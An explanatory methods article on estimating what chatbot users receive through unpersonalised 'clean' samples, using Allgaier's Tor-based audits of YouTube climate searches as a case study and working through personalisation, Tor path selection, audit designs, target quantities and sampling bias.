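# Unpersonalised random sampling of chatbot answers, after the Tor audits of YouTube search

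## Why it is hard to know what chatbot users receive

An unpersonalised sample of chatbot answers is a set of answers that a researcher collects in sessions where the service has no information about the user, such as account history, saved preferences or cookies from earlier visits. Researchers use these samples to estimate what ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products receive when they ask about a subject, for example what share of answers about a vaccine contain an error. The approach comes from the study of search results. Joachim Allgaier searched YouTube through the anonymity network Tor so that personal viewing history would not affect the list of videos.

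Two people can ask the same chatbot the same question and get different answers. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a user who mentions liking Thai food in one conversation and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account when it answers. Answers also vary by chance, so one person who asks the same question twice can get two different answers.

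Outsiders normally can't see the answers that chatbot users receive. A YouTube search returns a ranking of public videos that anyone can watch, but a chatbot's answer stays in the conversation that produced it unless the user shares it. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the field, describes material that algorithms select for people as hard to study because it changes constantly and soon disappears. Chatbot answers are an extreme case of this. Outsiders can't examine the rules behind the answers either. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chatbots handle elections, points out that the companies do not open their training data or their decisions about what to block to outside researchers. Outsiders therefore have to produce their own answers and give some reason to think that these resemble the answers other people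 get.

### The model and the product around it

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. People use a deployed system, which is the model plus everything the company adds to it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) base their study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, on this distinction and divide the path from question to answer into layers.

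When a user types a question into the interface, the app or website that ordinary people use to reach the chatbot, the company's servers first select which version of the model will handle it. This step, called routing, can depend on the user's subscription or on an experiment in which the company gives different versions to different groups. The system then adds text before the question, including hidden standing instructions from the company (the system prompt) and possibly text from the user's own settings and earlier conversations. If the product has web search, it may run a search and give the model the results. The model then writes an answer, using settings for randomness and length of reasoning that the company has chosen, and filters may check the text before the user sees it.

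A filter can replace the answer entirely. Stanusch and colleagues call it "active moderation" when a separate layer on top of the model stops a reply, and "passive" moderation when the company retrains the model itself. In one of their examples, from July 2024, Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about elections with a stock notice that it could not respond to the topic, and referred the user to Bing search. A researcher who questioned only the underlying model could easily miss a notice like that.

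Researchers can question the model more directly through an API (application programming interface), which lets software developers send text to a model without going through the consumer product. The table gives a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' list of layers.

| Layer | Interface | API |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The product selects it; account, plan or experiment group may play a part | The developer names a model |
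| Standing instructions | The company's hidden system prompt | None by default; the developer can write some |
| Information about the user | Custom instructions, memory, earlier conversation | Only what the developer sends |
| Randomness and reasoning | The company's defaults | The developer can change some settings |
| Web search and other tools | May start automatically | Off unless the developer asks for them |
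| Output | Formatted text, perhaps with citations, perhaps after filtering | The raw response |

The API suits large studies because a program can send thousands of questions through it in the same form. The chat interface is slower and harder to automate reliably, but it is what users use. Outsiders cannot see the layers between the user and the model through either route. If the same question gets different answers through the two routes, the cause may be the system prompt, a filter, or a slightly different version of the model, and companies generally do not reveal which version produced a given reply.

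### Personalisation

An unpersonalised sample is meant to remove one of these layers, the information about the user. A user's history here means whatever the service has on record about them from earlier chats, saved memories, settings or linked data. Personalisation means adjusting an answer to that history.

In ChatGPT the history can be large. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, though the list varies with the plan and the region. Saved memories were at first details that a user had asked ChatGPT to keep. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, an update in April 2025 extended memory to all of a user's past conversations, with a lighter version for free users. OpenAI has since described a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that assembles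 a memory from many conversations without any request from the user. Users may therefore not know which past remark changed an answer, and asking them in a survey would reveal little.

An auditor can deal with personalisation by removing it or by sampling it.

To remove personalisation, the auditor works in clean sessions, which have no account history, memory, custom instructions or stored cookies that the service could use to tailor its answers. A set of answers from clean sessions only is a clean sample. Stanusch and colleagues recommend a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation for each prompt, without logging in where the chatbot allows it. Wang and colleagues needed accounts, so they created new ones, switched off memory and chat history, and put every question in a fresh chat, in a browser that carried over nothing from earlier trials. They caution that a service might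 still react to signals that no setting controls, such as the browser's fingerprint, the combination of technical details by which a website can recognise a browser even without cookies. The term "clean" therefore covers only what someone outside the company can control.

To sample personalised answers, the auditor collects them from people with real histories, ideally in the proportions in which such people use the product. This is far more work than unpersonalised sampling, and it measures something different. An unpersonalised sample on the lunch question would contain what ChatGPT suggests to someone with no history, so it could not be used to work out how many users get a recommendation for Thai food.

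How much this matters depends on how users' histories affect what the auditor is counting. A user's taste in food probably has no effect on whether an answer about vaccines is correct. If histories make some users' answers less accurate and others' more accurate by about the same amount, the clean sample may still be close to the true average. But if memory makes a chatbot more likely to agree with what each user already believes, and the people who ask about vaccines are disproportionately people who doubt them, the clean sample would contain too few errors. Collecting ten times as many clean answers would not correct this.

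### How Tor works

Every device on the internet has an IP address, a number that tells a website where to send its reply. It usually gives away the visitor's country as well, and often the city. Tor keeps this number from the website by passing the traffic through a chain of other computers, called relays, which volunteers run. Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor* and the network's technical specification, Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*, describe the procedure:

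1. The Tor program on the user's computer downloads a signed directory of the available relays.
2. It chooses a path, typically of three relays. It picks the last one first, the exit relay, then the entry relay (the "guard"), then one for the middle.
3. It agrees on a separate set of encryption keys with each of the three and wraps the user's message in layers, one for each relay.
4. Each relay takes off one layer and passes on the rest. A relay has contact only with its neighbours in the chain, so the guard has the user's address but not the website's, and the exit relay has the website's but not the user's.
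5. The exit relay opens an ordinary connection to the website. As the Tor Project explains in its glossary, the address that the website sees is that of the exit relay.

A visitor in Vienna whose path ends at a relay in Amsterdam therefore looks like a visitor from Amsterdam.

The choice of relays is random, but the odds are uneven. Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, in *Do You See What I See?*, a 2016 study of how websites treat Tor users, explain that each relay carries a weight in proportion to its capacity, so that fast relays take more of the traffic. If relay *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, its chance of selection from the *n* relays that could fill the position is roughly

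*P(i)* = *w<sub>i</sub>* / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>*).

If there were only three possible exits, with weights of 60, 30 and 10, about 60 in every 100 connections would leave through the first. (The real calculation also adjusts the weights according to the position in the path, and it never puts two relays from the same operator's declared "family" on one path.) "Random" here means that Tor draws relays at random, weighted by bandwidth. This doesn't sample people, or countries in proportion to their population, and volunteers' fast computers are much more common in some countries than in others.

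Most users reach the network through Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox that provides some of the functions an auditor needs. The important one is "New Identity". According to Tor Project's *Managing identities and preventing linkability in Tor Browser*, this command closes all tabs and windows, clears cookies and browsing history, and uses new paths for every connection afterwards. A second command, "New Tor Circuit for this Site", only reloads the page over a new path and clears nothing. An auditor who relied on it would return from a different address with the old cookies, and the website could connect the two visits. The browser also normally sends all connections to a single website over the same path, so ten chats in ten tabs would all reach the chatbot from one exit relay. The guard stays the same for two to three months, but this does no harm to an audit because the guard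 never connects directly to the website.

Tor hides the user's address, but it does not undo a login. Someone who signs in to a website over Tor reveals who they are, though not where they are, according to Tor Project's *Am I totally anonymous if I use Tor Browser?* The language setting is also only partly hidden. Browsers send websites the user's preferred languages, and Tor Project's *How Tor Browser protects you against browser fingerprinting* says that a browser cannot completely hide language or operating system and still function, so Tor Browser only narrows the possibilities to a small set. Tor Browser also does not cover other programs on the same computer, so a chatbot's desktop app would still connect from the auditor's real address.

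The histories that OpenAI describes belong to accounts, so an auditor who logs in over Tor changes their apparent location but keeps their history. A signed-out chat in an ordinary private window removes the account history without Tor, but leaves the location unchanged. Tor can supply a chatbot audit with different addresses, provided the chatbot accepts visitors from exit relays, which some websites do not.

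### Kinds of outside audit

Studies of this sort have been called audits since the 1970s, when economists in the US housing department tested landlords for racial discrimination. They wanted to measure how common discrimination was rather than convict any one landlord. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) applied the method to internet platforms, where the target is usually a single company. They argued that a handful of trials by one person could not give a broad picture of a personalised system, and set out five designs for audits.

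In a code audit, researchers read the program itself. A US regulator set a precedent in 1984 when it ordered airline reservation systems to disclose how they ranked flights, after American Airlines had used its system to favour its own flights. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, whose behaviour depends on the data as much as on the code. In a noninvasive user audit, people answer questions about their normal use of a platform or share records of it. In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated queries and saves the results, without behaving like a user. In a sock puppet audit, the program poses as users with invented profiles or histories. In a crowdsourced audit, real people, paid or volunteering, carry out the researchers' queries and share the results.

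A clean sample falls somewhere in the middle of this list. It is a scraping audit if collected through the API, and closer to a sock puppet audit if collected through the interface, with a puppet that has no history. An auditor can also give puppets invented histories and change one detail at a time to test whether a given kind of history changes the answer, but this does not show how many real users have such a history.

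To learn what chatbot users receive, an auditor needs real users. One way to involve them is a field evaluation, a crowdsourced audit in which people enter the auditor's prompts in their own accounts and pass on the answers. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing the most promising of the five designs, partly because automated queries risked breaking a platform's terms of service and US computer-misuse law, while a person paid to type in a search probably breaks neither. Recruiting a panel of real users is expensive because its members have to differ in the ways that matter to the question. Many will also not want to share records that touch on their health or money.

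## How the Tor audits of YouTube search were done

Allgaier (2019), in *Science and Environmental Communication on YouTube*, asked whether YouTube search results for climate topics agree with climate science. In earlier studies of health videos, experts usually checked the accuracy of the most-viewed videos on a subject, such as the top 100 on a disease. Allgaier objected that this measures the quality of popular videos, regardless of how people found them. A video can get millions of views through links on Facebook or in news reports and still appear far down the search results.

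Scholars who study online content often rely on search engines because such content is hard to sample in other ways, according to Emmer and Strippel in *Stichprobenziehung für Online-Inhaltsanalysen*. But YouTube ranks results partly by a logged-in user's past searches and viewing, as Segerberg and Magnani (2025) explain in *Visual digital intermediaries and global climate communication*, so a researcher who searches in an ordinary browser may get a list that reflects their own habits. Allgaier feared that personalised results would bias such samples, and he used Tor to avoid this.

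### The procedure

Allgaier chose ten English search terms. Four were general: "climate", "climate change", "climate science" and "global warming". Four concerned climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming: "climate engineering", "geoengineering", "climate manipulation" and "climate modification". The last two, "chemtrails" and "climate hacking", were control terms that opponents of mainstream science often use. Believers in chemtrails think the white trails behind aircraft contain substances that someone is secretly spraying on the population.

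For each term he followed the same steps:

1. He cleared the cookies and the cache and opened YouTube through Tor, with the default search settings in English and no filters.
2. He entered the term and recorded the results.
3. He repeated the search at least twice, each time with a new Tor identity.
4. He compared the lists, and used the third if it shared more than 80% of its results with the two before it. Every term passed this test.
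5. He took the first 20 videos on that list, which is typically all of YouTube's first page of results, and watched them one by one.

Allgaier compared what each video said about the climate with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. If most statements in a video agreed with the IPCC, he counted it as supporting the scientific consensus. If the statements for and against were balanced, he counted it as a debate. If most contradicted the IPCC, he counted it as denial. Videos that endorsed chemtrails or similar theories about secret manipulation of the weather went into a fourth category. He wrote the paper alone and reports no check of his coding against a second person's.

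### What the searches returned

Allgaier published first results in 2016, from seven search terms and 140 videos. The 2019 paper covers ten terms and 200 videos. Of these, 89 supported the consensus, 4 were debates, 16 denied climate change and 91 promoted conspiracy theories. The table gives his counts for each term, with views in thousands. "Opposing" views are the combined view counts of the denial and conspiracy videos.

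| Search term | Consensus | Debate | Denial | Conspiracy | Consensus views (thousands) | Opposing views (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,256 | 57 |
| Climate change | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6,420 | 23 |
| Climate science | 16 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2,593 | 129 |
| Global warming | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6,455 | 354 |
| Climate engineering | 9 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 17 | 300 |
| Climate hacking | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 86 | 540 |
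| Climate manipulation (2016) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 172 |
| Geoengineering | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 30 | 1,505 |
| Climate modification (2018) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 | 8,449 |
| Chemtrails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 82 | 5,410 |
| **All terms** | **89** | **4** | **16** | **91** | **16,942** | **16,940** |

The four general terms mostly led to accurate videos, many of them from television news and documentaries. Of the 80 videos found with these terms, 68 supported the consensus. Of the 120 found with the other six terms, 97 opposed it.

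The paper became known for the finding that a majority of the videos, 107 of 200, opposed the consensus. That majority depends on two search terms that Allgaier added later to enlarge the sample. He searched for the first eight terms between January 31 and December 15, 2015, then added "climate manipulation" on April 29, 2016 and "climate modification" on December 5, 2018. The two added terms returned 36 of the opposing videos and only 3 of the supporting ones. Most of the videos from the first eight terms supported the consensus, with 86 for it and 71 against.

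The total also gives every term the same weight, regardless of how often people search for it. Fitzgeorge-Balfour wrote in the publisher's press release, *The geoengineering of consent* (2019), that people using YouTube to learn about climate science would see mostly content opposed to the scientific consensus. But in Allgaier's study, 16 of the 20 videos he coded for the search term "climate science" supported the consensus.

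The consensus videos had only 2,294 more views than the opposing videos, out of about 34 million, and this near tie is a coincidence. Half of the opposing videos' views come from "climate modification", the term Allgaier searched for in December 2018. Without it, the consensus videos would be ahead by about two to one. The most-watched video in the sample, a conspiracy video with 5.3 million views, went online in August 2017, so none of the earlier searches could have found it. The consensus total depends just as heavily on a few videos. In an interview that Lockley (2019) reposted under the title *YouTube — Fix Your AI for Climate Change!*, Allgaier said the opposing videos would have had more views if one left out a few items such as a comedy sketch by John Oliver, which had 4.9 million.

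View counts also don't measure what searchers watch, because they include everyone who has played a video since its upload, even people who followed a link from elsewhere. Older videos have had more time to collect views. Allgaier recorded his counts over almost four years, and concluded that a study like this should ideally collect all its videos on one day.

DeSmog's *YouTube's Video Suggestion Engine Boosted Climate Science Denial as World Warmed* (2019) noted that most of the searches were four years old when the paper appeared. A YouTube spokesperson had told *The Guardian* that the company was reducing recommendations of borderline content. In the interview, Allgaier complained that Google's press staff dismissed the sample as old and assured journalists that YouTube had fixed the problem, but did not answer when asked what had changed. His own data offer little evidence of whether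 it had been fixed. In July 2018, YouTube began to place short encyclopedia extracts beside videos on conspiracy theories. Five months later, 19 of the 20 videos he coded for "climate modification" still promoted a conspiracy theory, but he had not searched for that term in 2015, so the data don't show whether the results had improved.

### Replaced videos

In the 2019 study, Allgaier watched no video twice. If a search returned a video he already had from another term, he skipped it and took one from further down the list. He did the same with irrelevant results, such as advertisements for heat pumps under "climate modification". The 20 videos he coded for a term are therefore not always the 20 a searcher would have seen on the first page.

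Replacing irrelevant videos can change the percentages considerably. Suppose a first page has 14 conspiracy videos, one scientific video and five advertisements for heat pumps, so 70% of the videos promote conspiracy theories. If the auditor replaces the advertisements with the next five relevant videos, and all five promote conspiracy theories, the share in the coded set rises to 95%. Allgaier does not report how many videos he replaced, so readers can't reconstruct the original pages.

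Replacing duplicates also undercounts videos that appear under several closely related terms. A popular chemtrails video might appear under "chemtrails", "geoengineering" and "climate engineering", so a person who tried all three searches would see it three times. In the coded set it counts once, under whichever term Allgaier searched for first, and less prominent videos fill the other two places. Such overlap can be large. In *An Exploration of e-Cigarette–Related Search Items on YouTube*, Dashtian, Murthy and Kong (2022) found that 1,674 of 5,875 videos (28%) were repeats from another search term. They kept these repeats when they analysed how the terms were related and removed them only to classify the videos by theme. Searchers see duplicates and irrelevant results, so an auditor who wants to know what searchers see should count both.

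### What was random

Only Tor's choice of relays involved chance in what Allgaier calls his "randomized sample" of videos. He picked the search terms himself and took the top videos from each list in order, so a video that YouTube ranked 21st or lower could be selected only if one above it dropped out.

Drawing a random sample of YouTube videos is very different from auditing YouTube search. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew one to describe YouTube as a whole, in *Dialing for Videos*. They generated random video addresses and kept those that led to a video, a method that a blog post about the project, *How big is YouTube?*, compares to dialling random telephone numbers. If YouTube had a billion videos, only about one address in 18.4 billion would work. Shortcuts made the search roughly 32,000 times as efficient, which still leaves more than half a million tries for each video, and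 the team collected more than 10,000 videos over several months. Members of the team have since described tools for randomly sampling YouTube and TikTok, in *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026). A random sample can show what share of all YouTube videos promote conspiracy theories, but it can't answer Allgaier's question, because a search engine shows people only a few videos that it has ranked highly.

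The searches were not a random sample of users either. The "New Identity" command, as the Tor Project describes it, gives the searcher a blank browser and a new path, without anyone else's cookies, account or viewing history. Allgaier said in the interview that a searcher on Tor still has filter bubbles, the narrow selections that personalisation produces, "but they're other people's bubbles". This misdescribes Tor, whose users share only the address of the exit relay. YouTube could in principle adjust its results to what other people had done from that address, but Allgaier could not observe whether it did. He acknowledged that he could not look inside Tor and knew only that he had a new profile and an end node in another country.

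The new identities provided a series of visitors with no history, at different addresses. With only three searches per term, the variety of addresses was limited. If 5% of Tor connections leave the network in a particular country, the chance that three independent connections all miss that country is 0.95³, or about 86%.

Allgaier described his target more cautiously over time. In 2016 he wanted to approximate what an "average internet user" finds. In the 2019 paper this became an "average (Tor) internet user", and he warned that Tor users might differ from the rest of the population in their views about science and conspiracy theories. That warning does not quite fit the design, because he never observed what other Tor users searched for or watched. Their opinions could affect his results only if YouTube responded to past traffic from the same exit relays. More exactly, his visitor was someone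 with no history who searched in English, with default settings, from the address of a Tor exit relay. He made no comparison with real users, so his results do not show whether they get similar lists.

### What the repeated searches show

Repeating the searches tested whether the results were stable. If a term's results had depended heavily on the exit relay or changed a great deal between searches, its three lists would have differed and the term would have failed the 80% test.

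Under the rule, two lists of 20 videos must overlap by more than 80%, so at most 3 videos can differ. The number of conspiracy videos under one term could change by no more than 3, or 15 percentage points, between the third list and an earlier one. Such changes are far too small to explain the contrast between "climate change", with no conspiracy videos, and "geoengineering", with 18. The overall majority is much less secure. It exceeds half of the sample by only 7 videos, while up to 30 could change across the ten terms without breaking the rule. It would be surprising if most of those changes went in the same direction, but the rule allows it. The rule also applies to the lists as YouTube returned them, before Allgaier replaced any videos.

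Agreement between the lists does not prove that they were typical of what other people saw. If YouTube had treated all Tor visitors differently from other visitors, all three lists would have shown the same distortion and still agreed. The language of the search may explain part of the agreement. Segerberg and Magnani searched for "climate change" with settings for 232 countries, in their official languages, and found that countries sharing a world language got much the same videos, as France, Canada and Cameroon did in French. Allgaier searched in English every time, so changing the exit country may have made little difference.

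An auditor of chatbots could not apply the 80% rule in this form. YouTube videos have fixed addresses, so it is easy to count how many appear in two lists. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and two answers can make the same factual claims with hardly a sentence in common. The auditor would first have to code the answers, for example as accurate or inaccurate, and then compare the codes. The auditor also needs repeated runs to estimate how often an error occurs, because a chatbot's wording normally depends partly on chance and each run samples the answers it might give to that prompt. Keeping only the third answer would lose most of that information.

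### Tor with invented users

Dashtian and colleagues used Tor for a different purpose in their study of e-cigarettes. They created 16 sock puppets, each a YouTube account for a fictitious person aged 16 or 24, male or female, with a name common among African American, Hispanic or White Americans. They got a new SIM card for each account and searched on an Android phone that sent its traffic through Tor. They entered 18 terms, such as "vape juice" and "disposable e-cigs", and requested 140 videos for each. Between accounts, they restored the phone to its factory settings and changed the Tor address.

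Murthy, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of User Profile Attributes on e-Cigarette–Related Searches on YouTube*, used the same data to compare the accounts. They sorted the videos into product reviews, instructions for using or modifying e-cigarettes, health information and other material. Human coders labelled 1,000 videos with close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and the team trained a program on those labels to classify the rest. Instructional videos were the most common kind for the 16-year-olds, at 37.5%, while product reviews were the most common for the 24-year-olds, at 39.2%. The team concluded that YouTube took age and sex into account.

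If that is right, a searcher with no account would not see what a 16-year-old sees, even a 16-year-old who had never watched a video. But the use of Tor weakens the comparison. The researchers used it to stop YouTube from tailoring results to location. Tor hid the phone's real location but gave each account a different one, so the accounts differed in apparent location as well as in age, sex and name. The researchers also ran the searches on different days, with two or three accounts a day.

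The number of videos suggests that the lists varied a good deal. If every account had received the same 140 videos for each term, the researchers would have collected 18 × 140 = 2,520, counting each video once per term, but they collected 5,875. Some of this variation may come from age or sex and some from the exit relay, the date or chance. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed to run the same account several times, as Allgaier did with his searches, or to send all the accounts through one fixed address.

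### What the design did well

Allgaier's most reliable finding is the difference between search terms, because he sent the same kind of visitor to YouTube each time and changed only the query. "Geoengineering", a word that scientists use, returned almost the same share of conspiracy videos as "chemtrails". The control terms gave him a standard for what a search dominated by conspiracy theories looks like. Allgaier also found a likely cause. A leading chemtrails website had advised its followers to write "geoengineering" and "climate engineering" instead of "chemtrails", because "chemtrails" led people to pages about hoaxes. A study of the most-viewed climate videos could easily have missed this, because the effect depends on which videos a particular word brings up.

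The procedure was also cheap, and anyone with the free Tor software could repeat it. Allgaier fixed the number of videos per term and recorded all the results of every search. Some recent YouTube studies do less to check whether results are stable. *Public Communication of Foodborne Mycotoxin Risks on YouTube™*, a study of videos about toxins from mould, used a single search, run from Türkiye on December 10, 2025, after cookies and history were cleared, so it had no second list for comparison. It did list all 170 positions in the results, including the videos later excluded, so a reader can reconstruct what the search returned. *Quality and guideline adherence of child-oriented toothbrushing videos on YouTube* used searches made in a private browser window without logging in. It took the first 60 videos for each keyword and recorded everything on January 20, 2026, which avoids the problem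 Allgaier had with view counts from different years.

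## Deciding what the sample should estimate

Allgaier described his target as what an average internet user finds on YouTube. An audit of chatbots needs a more exact target, because "average" and "typical" can each mean several things. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), a sociology methods article, recommends that researchers precisely define the quantity they want to know, separately from any statistical model they use to estimate it.

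*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for such definitions, in which an evaluation measures the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In its example, the makers of a fictional search chatbot want to know the prevalence (the amount) of stereotyping (the concept) in its responses (the instances) to typical user queries (the population). If they tested it only with queries designed to provoke stereotypes, they would vastly overestimate the prevalence.

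### What "typical" can mean

Suppose three people ask a chatbot about vaccines during the same month. The numbers are invented.

| User | Answers received | Answers with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Of the 100 answers, 11 contain an error, so the average error rate over answers is 11%. The average over users, which counts each person once however much they ask, is 25%. The most common answer is correct. Error rates for individual users range from 5% to 50%.

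The average over answers suits questions about a product's total output, such as how much false information about vaccines a chatbot gives out. YouTube's Violative View Rate is a measure of this kind. Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the estimated percentage of views that go to videos that break the site's rules. Someone who watches videos all day counts for more in this rate than someone who watches one. Google calculates the rate from a sample of real views, but outsiders cannot draw such a sample of chatbot answers.

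The average over users suits questions about how well a chatbot serves the people who use it. It equals the average over answers if heavy and light users have the same error rate on average, but there is some reason to expect a difference. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found that the more active ones brought it more complex tasks and more often completed them. (Their measure of completion is rough, since two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them.)

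A few people can also account for most of the answers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined requests for fiction in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their data. About 2% of users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, although the number of users was estimated from IP addresses. An average over those answers would mostly describe the tastes of that 2%.

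To find out whether a chatbot normally gives the right date for an election, a fact-checker needs its most common answer. That answer does not show how often the chatbot gets the date wrong, because it is the same for a chatbot that is right 60% of the time as for one that is right 95% of the time. For open requests, such as a film to watch, the most common answer may reach only a small minority of users.

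Questions about harm often require an estimate of how much users differ, because an average can make a pattern concentrated in a few people look like a mild tendency among everybody. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotional use in the conversations of roughly 6,000 heavy users. For most of the classifiers, most users showed the sign rarely or almost never. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

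The spread also determines how many people get at least one bad answer. If 1% of answers contain an error and a person receives 50 answers a month, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%, provided the errors are independent. For the same reason, a company's figures for users and for messages can differ widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that only 0.01% of messages contained such signs. One such message in a week is enough to count the user, while that person's other messages lower the share of messages.

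### The target quantity as a formula

The chance that an answer contains an error depends on the prompt *x* (including earlier messages in the same chat), the user's history *h*, the region *r*, the product *m* (including the subscription tier) and the date *d*. We write this chance as *p*(*x*, *h*, *r*, *m*, *d*).

Now let *w*(*x*, *h*, *r*, *m*, *d*) be the share of all the answers users receive that they receive under that combination of conditions. The shares add up to 1. The target quantity, as an average over answers, is

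*T* = Σ *w*(*x*, *h*, *r*, *m*, *d*) × *p*(*x*, *h*, *r*, *m*, *d*),

where Σ means adding up the products for every combination. The same formula gives the average over users if each user has an equal total weight, divided among that person's answers. For the spread, the auditor would calculate a separate *T* for each user and compare them.

The weights describe how users combine these conditions. An auditor who knew only how common each prompt and each kind of history was could not calculate *T*, because the two may be related. People who doubt vaccines, for example, may ask in more leading words and also have a history full of similar conversations.

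A clean sample estimates a different quantity:

*C* = Σ *v*(*x*, *r*, *m*, *d*) × *p*(*x*, none, *r*, *m*, *d*).

The history is always "none", and the auditor chooses the weights *v*. If the auditor sends ten prompts equally often to one product, from one country, on one day, each prompt has a weight of one tenth and everything else users do has a weight of zero.

Here is an invented example in which only history matters. Users with no history receive 40% of the answers, and 10% of those contain an error. Users with a history receive the other 60%, with an error rate of 20%. The share of errors among all the answers is

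*T* = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

The clean sample contains only answers of the first kind, so *C* = 10%. The auditor would miss more than a third of the errors even if they collected and coded every answer correctly.

### Four sources of bias

The difference between *T* and *C* is the bias of the clean sample. We can divide this bias into parts by imagining the clean sample changing into the real mixture of answers one step at a time, and noting how much the error rate changes at each step.

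1. **Prompt weights.** Replace the auditor's prompts with the ones people send, each as often as they send it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the effect with prompts about sexual content and about violence or extremism. Models refused the two kinds at similar rates, but the estimated frequency with which users would get sexual content was about ten times as high, because people asked for it far more often. Those estimates used WildChat, which according to Hicke and Tomlinson over-represents heavy users, so even weights taken from real conversations can be wrong.
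2. **Regions.** Send each prompt from the places where its real senders live. A chatbot may explain Dutch voting rules correctly and Austrian ones badly, and an auditor whose connections all leave Tor in Amsterdam could miss the second problem.
3. **Product or tier.** Give each prompt to the version of the chatbot that its senders use. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* puts the "thinking power" used by a typical power user at seven times that of a typical user, so a sample from the free tier may say little about the answers heavy users get. Published figures cover only some of the products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes messages from individual plans and leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex.
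4. **History.** Give each sender their real history. The error rate is now *T*.

The four movements add up exactly to *T* − *C*, but their individual sizes can depend on the order of the steps. For example, if memory has more effect in a paid product than in a free one, the extra effect counts towards whichever the auditor changes later, memory or product. The date needs no separate step if the auditor collects answers in the period the audit is meant to describe. Using a March sample to describe December adds a fifth source of bias.

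The biases from prompt choice and missing histories can also offset each other. Suppose the auditor in the invented example picked harder prompts than people usually send, and so found errors in 15% of the clean answers. That is only one point below the true 16%, because the hard prompts added five points and the missing histories subtracted six. Correcting only the prompts would lower the estimate to 10%, further from the truth. A clean sample that happens to match the true figure on one subject may therefore be far off on another.

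### Why more runs do not remove the bias

More runs reduce the effect of chance on any estimate. In the invented example, 100 independent clean runs would give an estimate of about 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. With 10,000 runs, the margin would shrink to about 0.6 points. The larger study would therefore appear to rule out a true figure close to 16%, which the smaller one would at least leave possible.

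*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documented this problem in surveys about COVID-19. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of US adults who had received a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully, came much closer to the official figure. The researchers calculated that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have had the same average squared error as the Facebook survey in April 2021.

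The same calculation works for the invented chatbot audit. A random sample of *n* answers that users had received would have an average squared error of 0.16 × 0.84 / *n*. The clean sample's bias of 6 points gives it a squared error of 0.06<sup>2</sup>, plus a negligible amount for chance. The two are equal when *n* is about 37, so 37 answers drawn at random from real use would estimate what users receive about as accurately as 10,000 clean runs.

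### When a clean sample is right as it stands

If the audit is about people who have no history, the missing history causes no bias. Logged-out use is fairly common. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports web traffic from US desktop computers in July 2025, with 31,320 messages to ChatGPT from logged-out users and 184,030 from logged-in users, so about 15% came from logged-out users. Among households in a smaller panel that visited ChatGPT that month, 26% made at least one logged-out request. That figure is probably too high, because a logged-in user's browser can also make such requests while a page loads. The data don't cover phones. The auditor still has to match the prompts, regions and product to those of logged-out users.

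New account holders also start without a history, but may soon acquire one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had created 96% of 2,050 saved memories from 80 users without the user asking. An unpersonalised sample describes the answers to a new user's first questions better than the answers the same person gets a month later.

Clean samples also suit comparisons under fixed conditions, such as between two versions of a product or between the same product in June and December. If the auditor keeps the prompts, location and settings the same, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from a change on the company's side. Wang and colleagues compared chat interfaces with APIs this way, using the same subscription plan for all their accounts with any one company. They did not compare the companies with each other, because the number of accounts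 and the type of plan differed between them.

Comparing clean samples shows what changed for users with no history. It shows the change for all users only if the bias stays the same, and biases can change over time. The error in the Facebook survey grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccinations as well as their level. The survey's operators, replying in *Big data, big problems* (2021), accepted that its size did not guarantee accuracy but maintained that it was still useful for purposes such as deciding which areas should get resources.

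In the invented chatbot example, suppose an update lowers the error rate from 10% to 8% for users without a history and raises it from 20% to 25% for users with one. Clean samples taken before and after the update would correctly show an improvement for users without a history, but the share of errors among all answers would rise from 16% to 18.2%.
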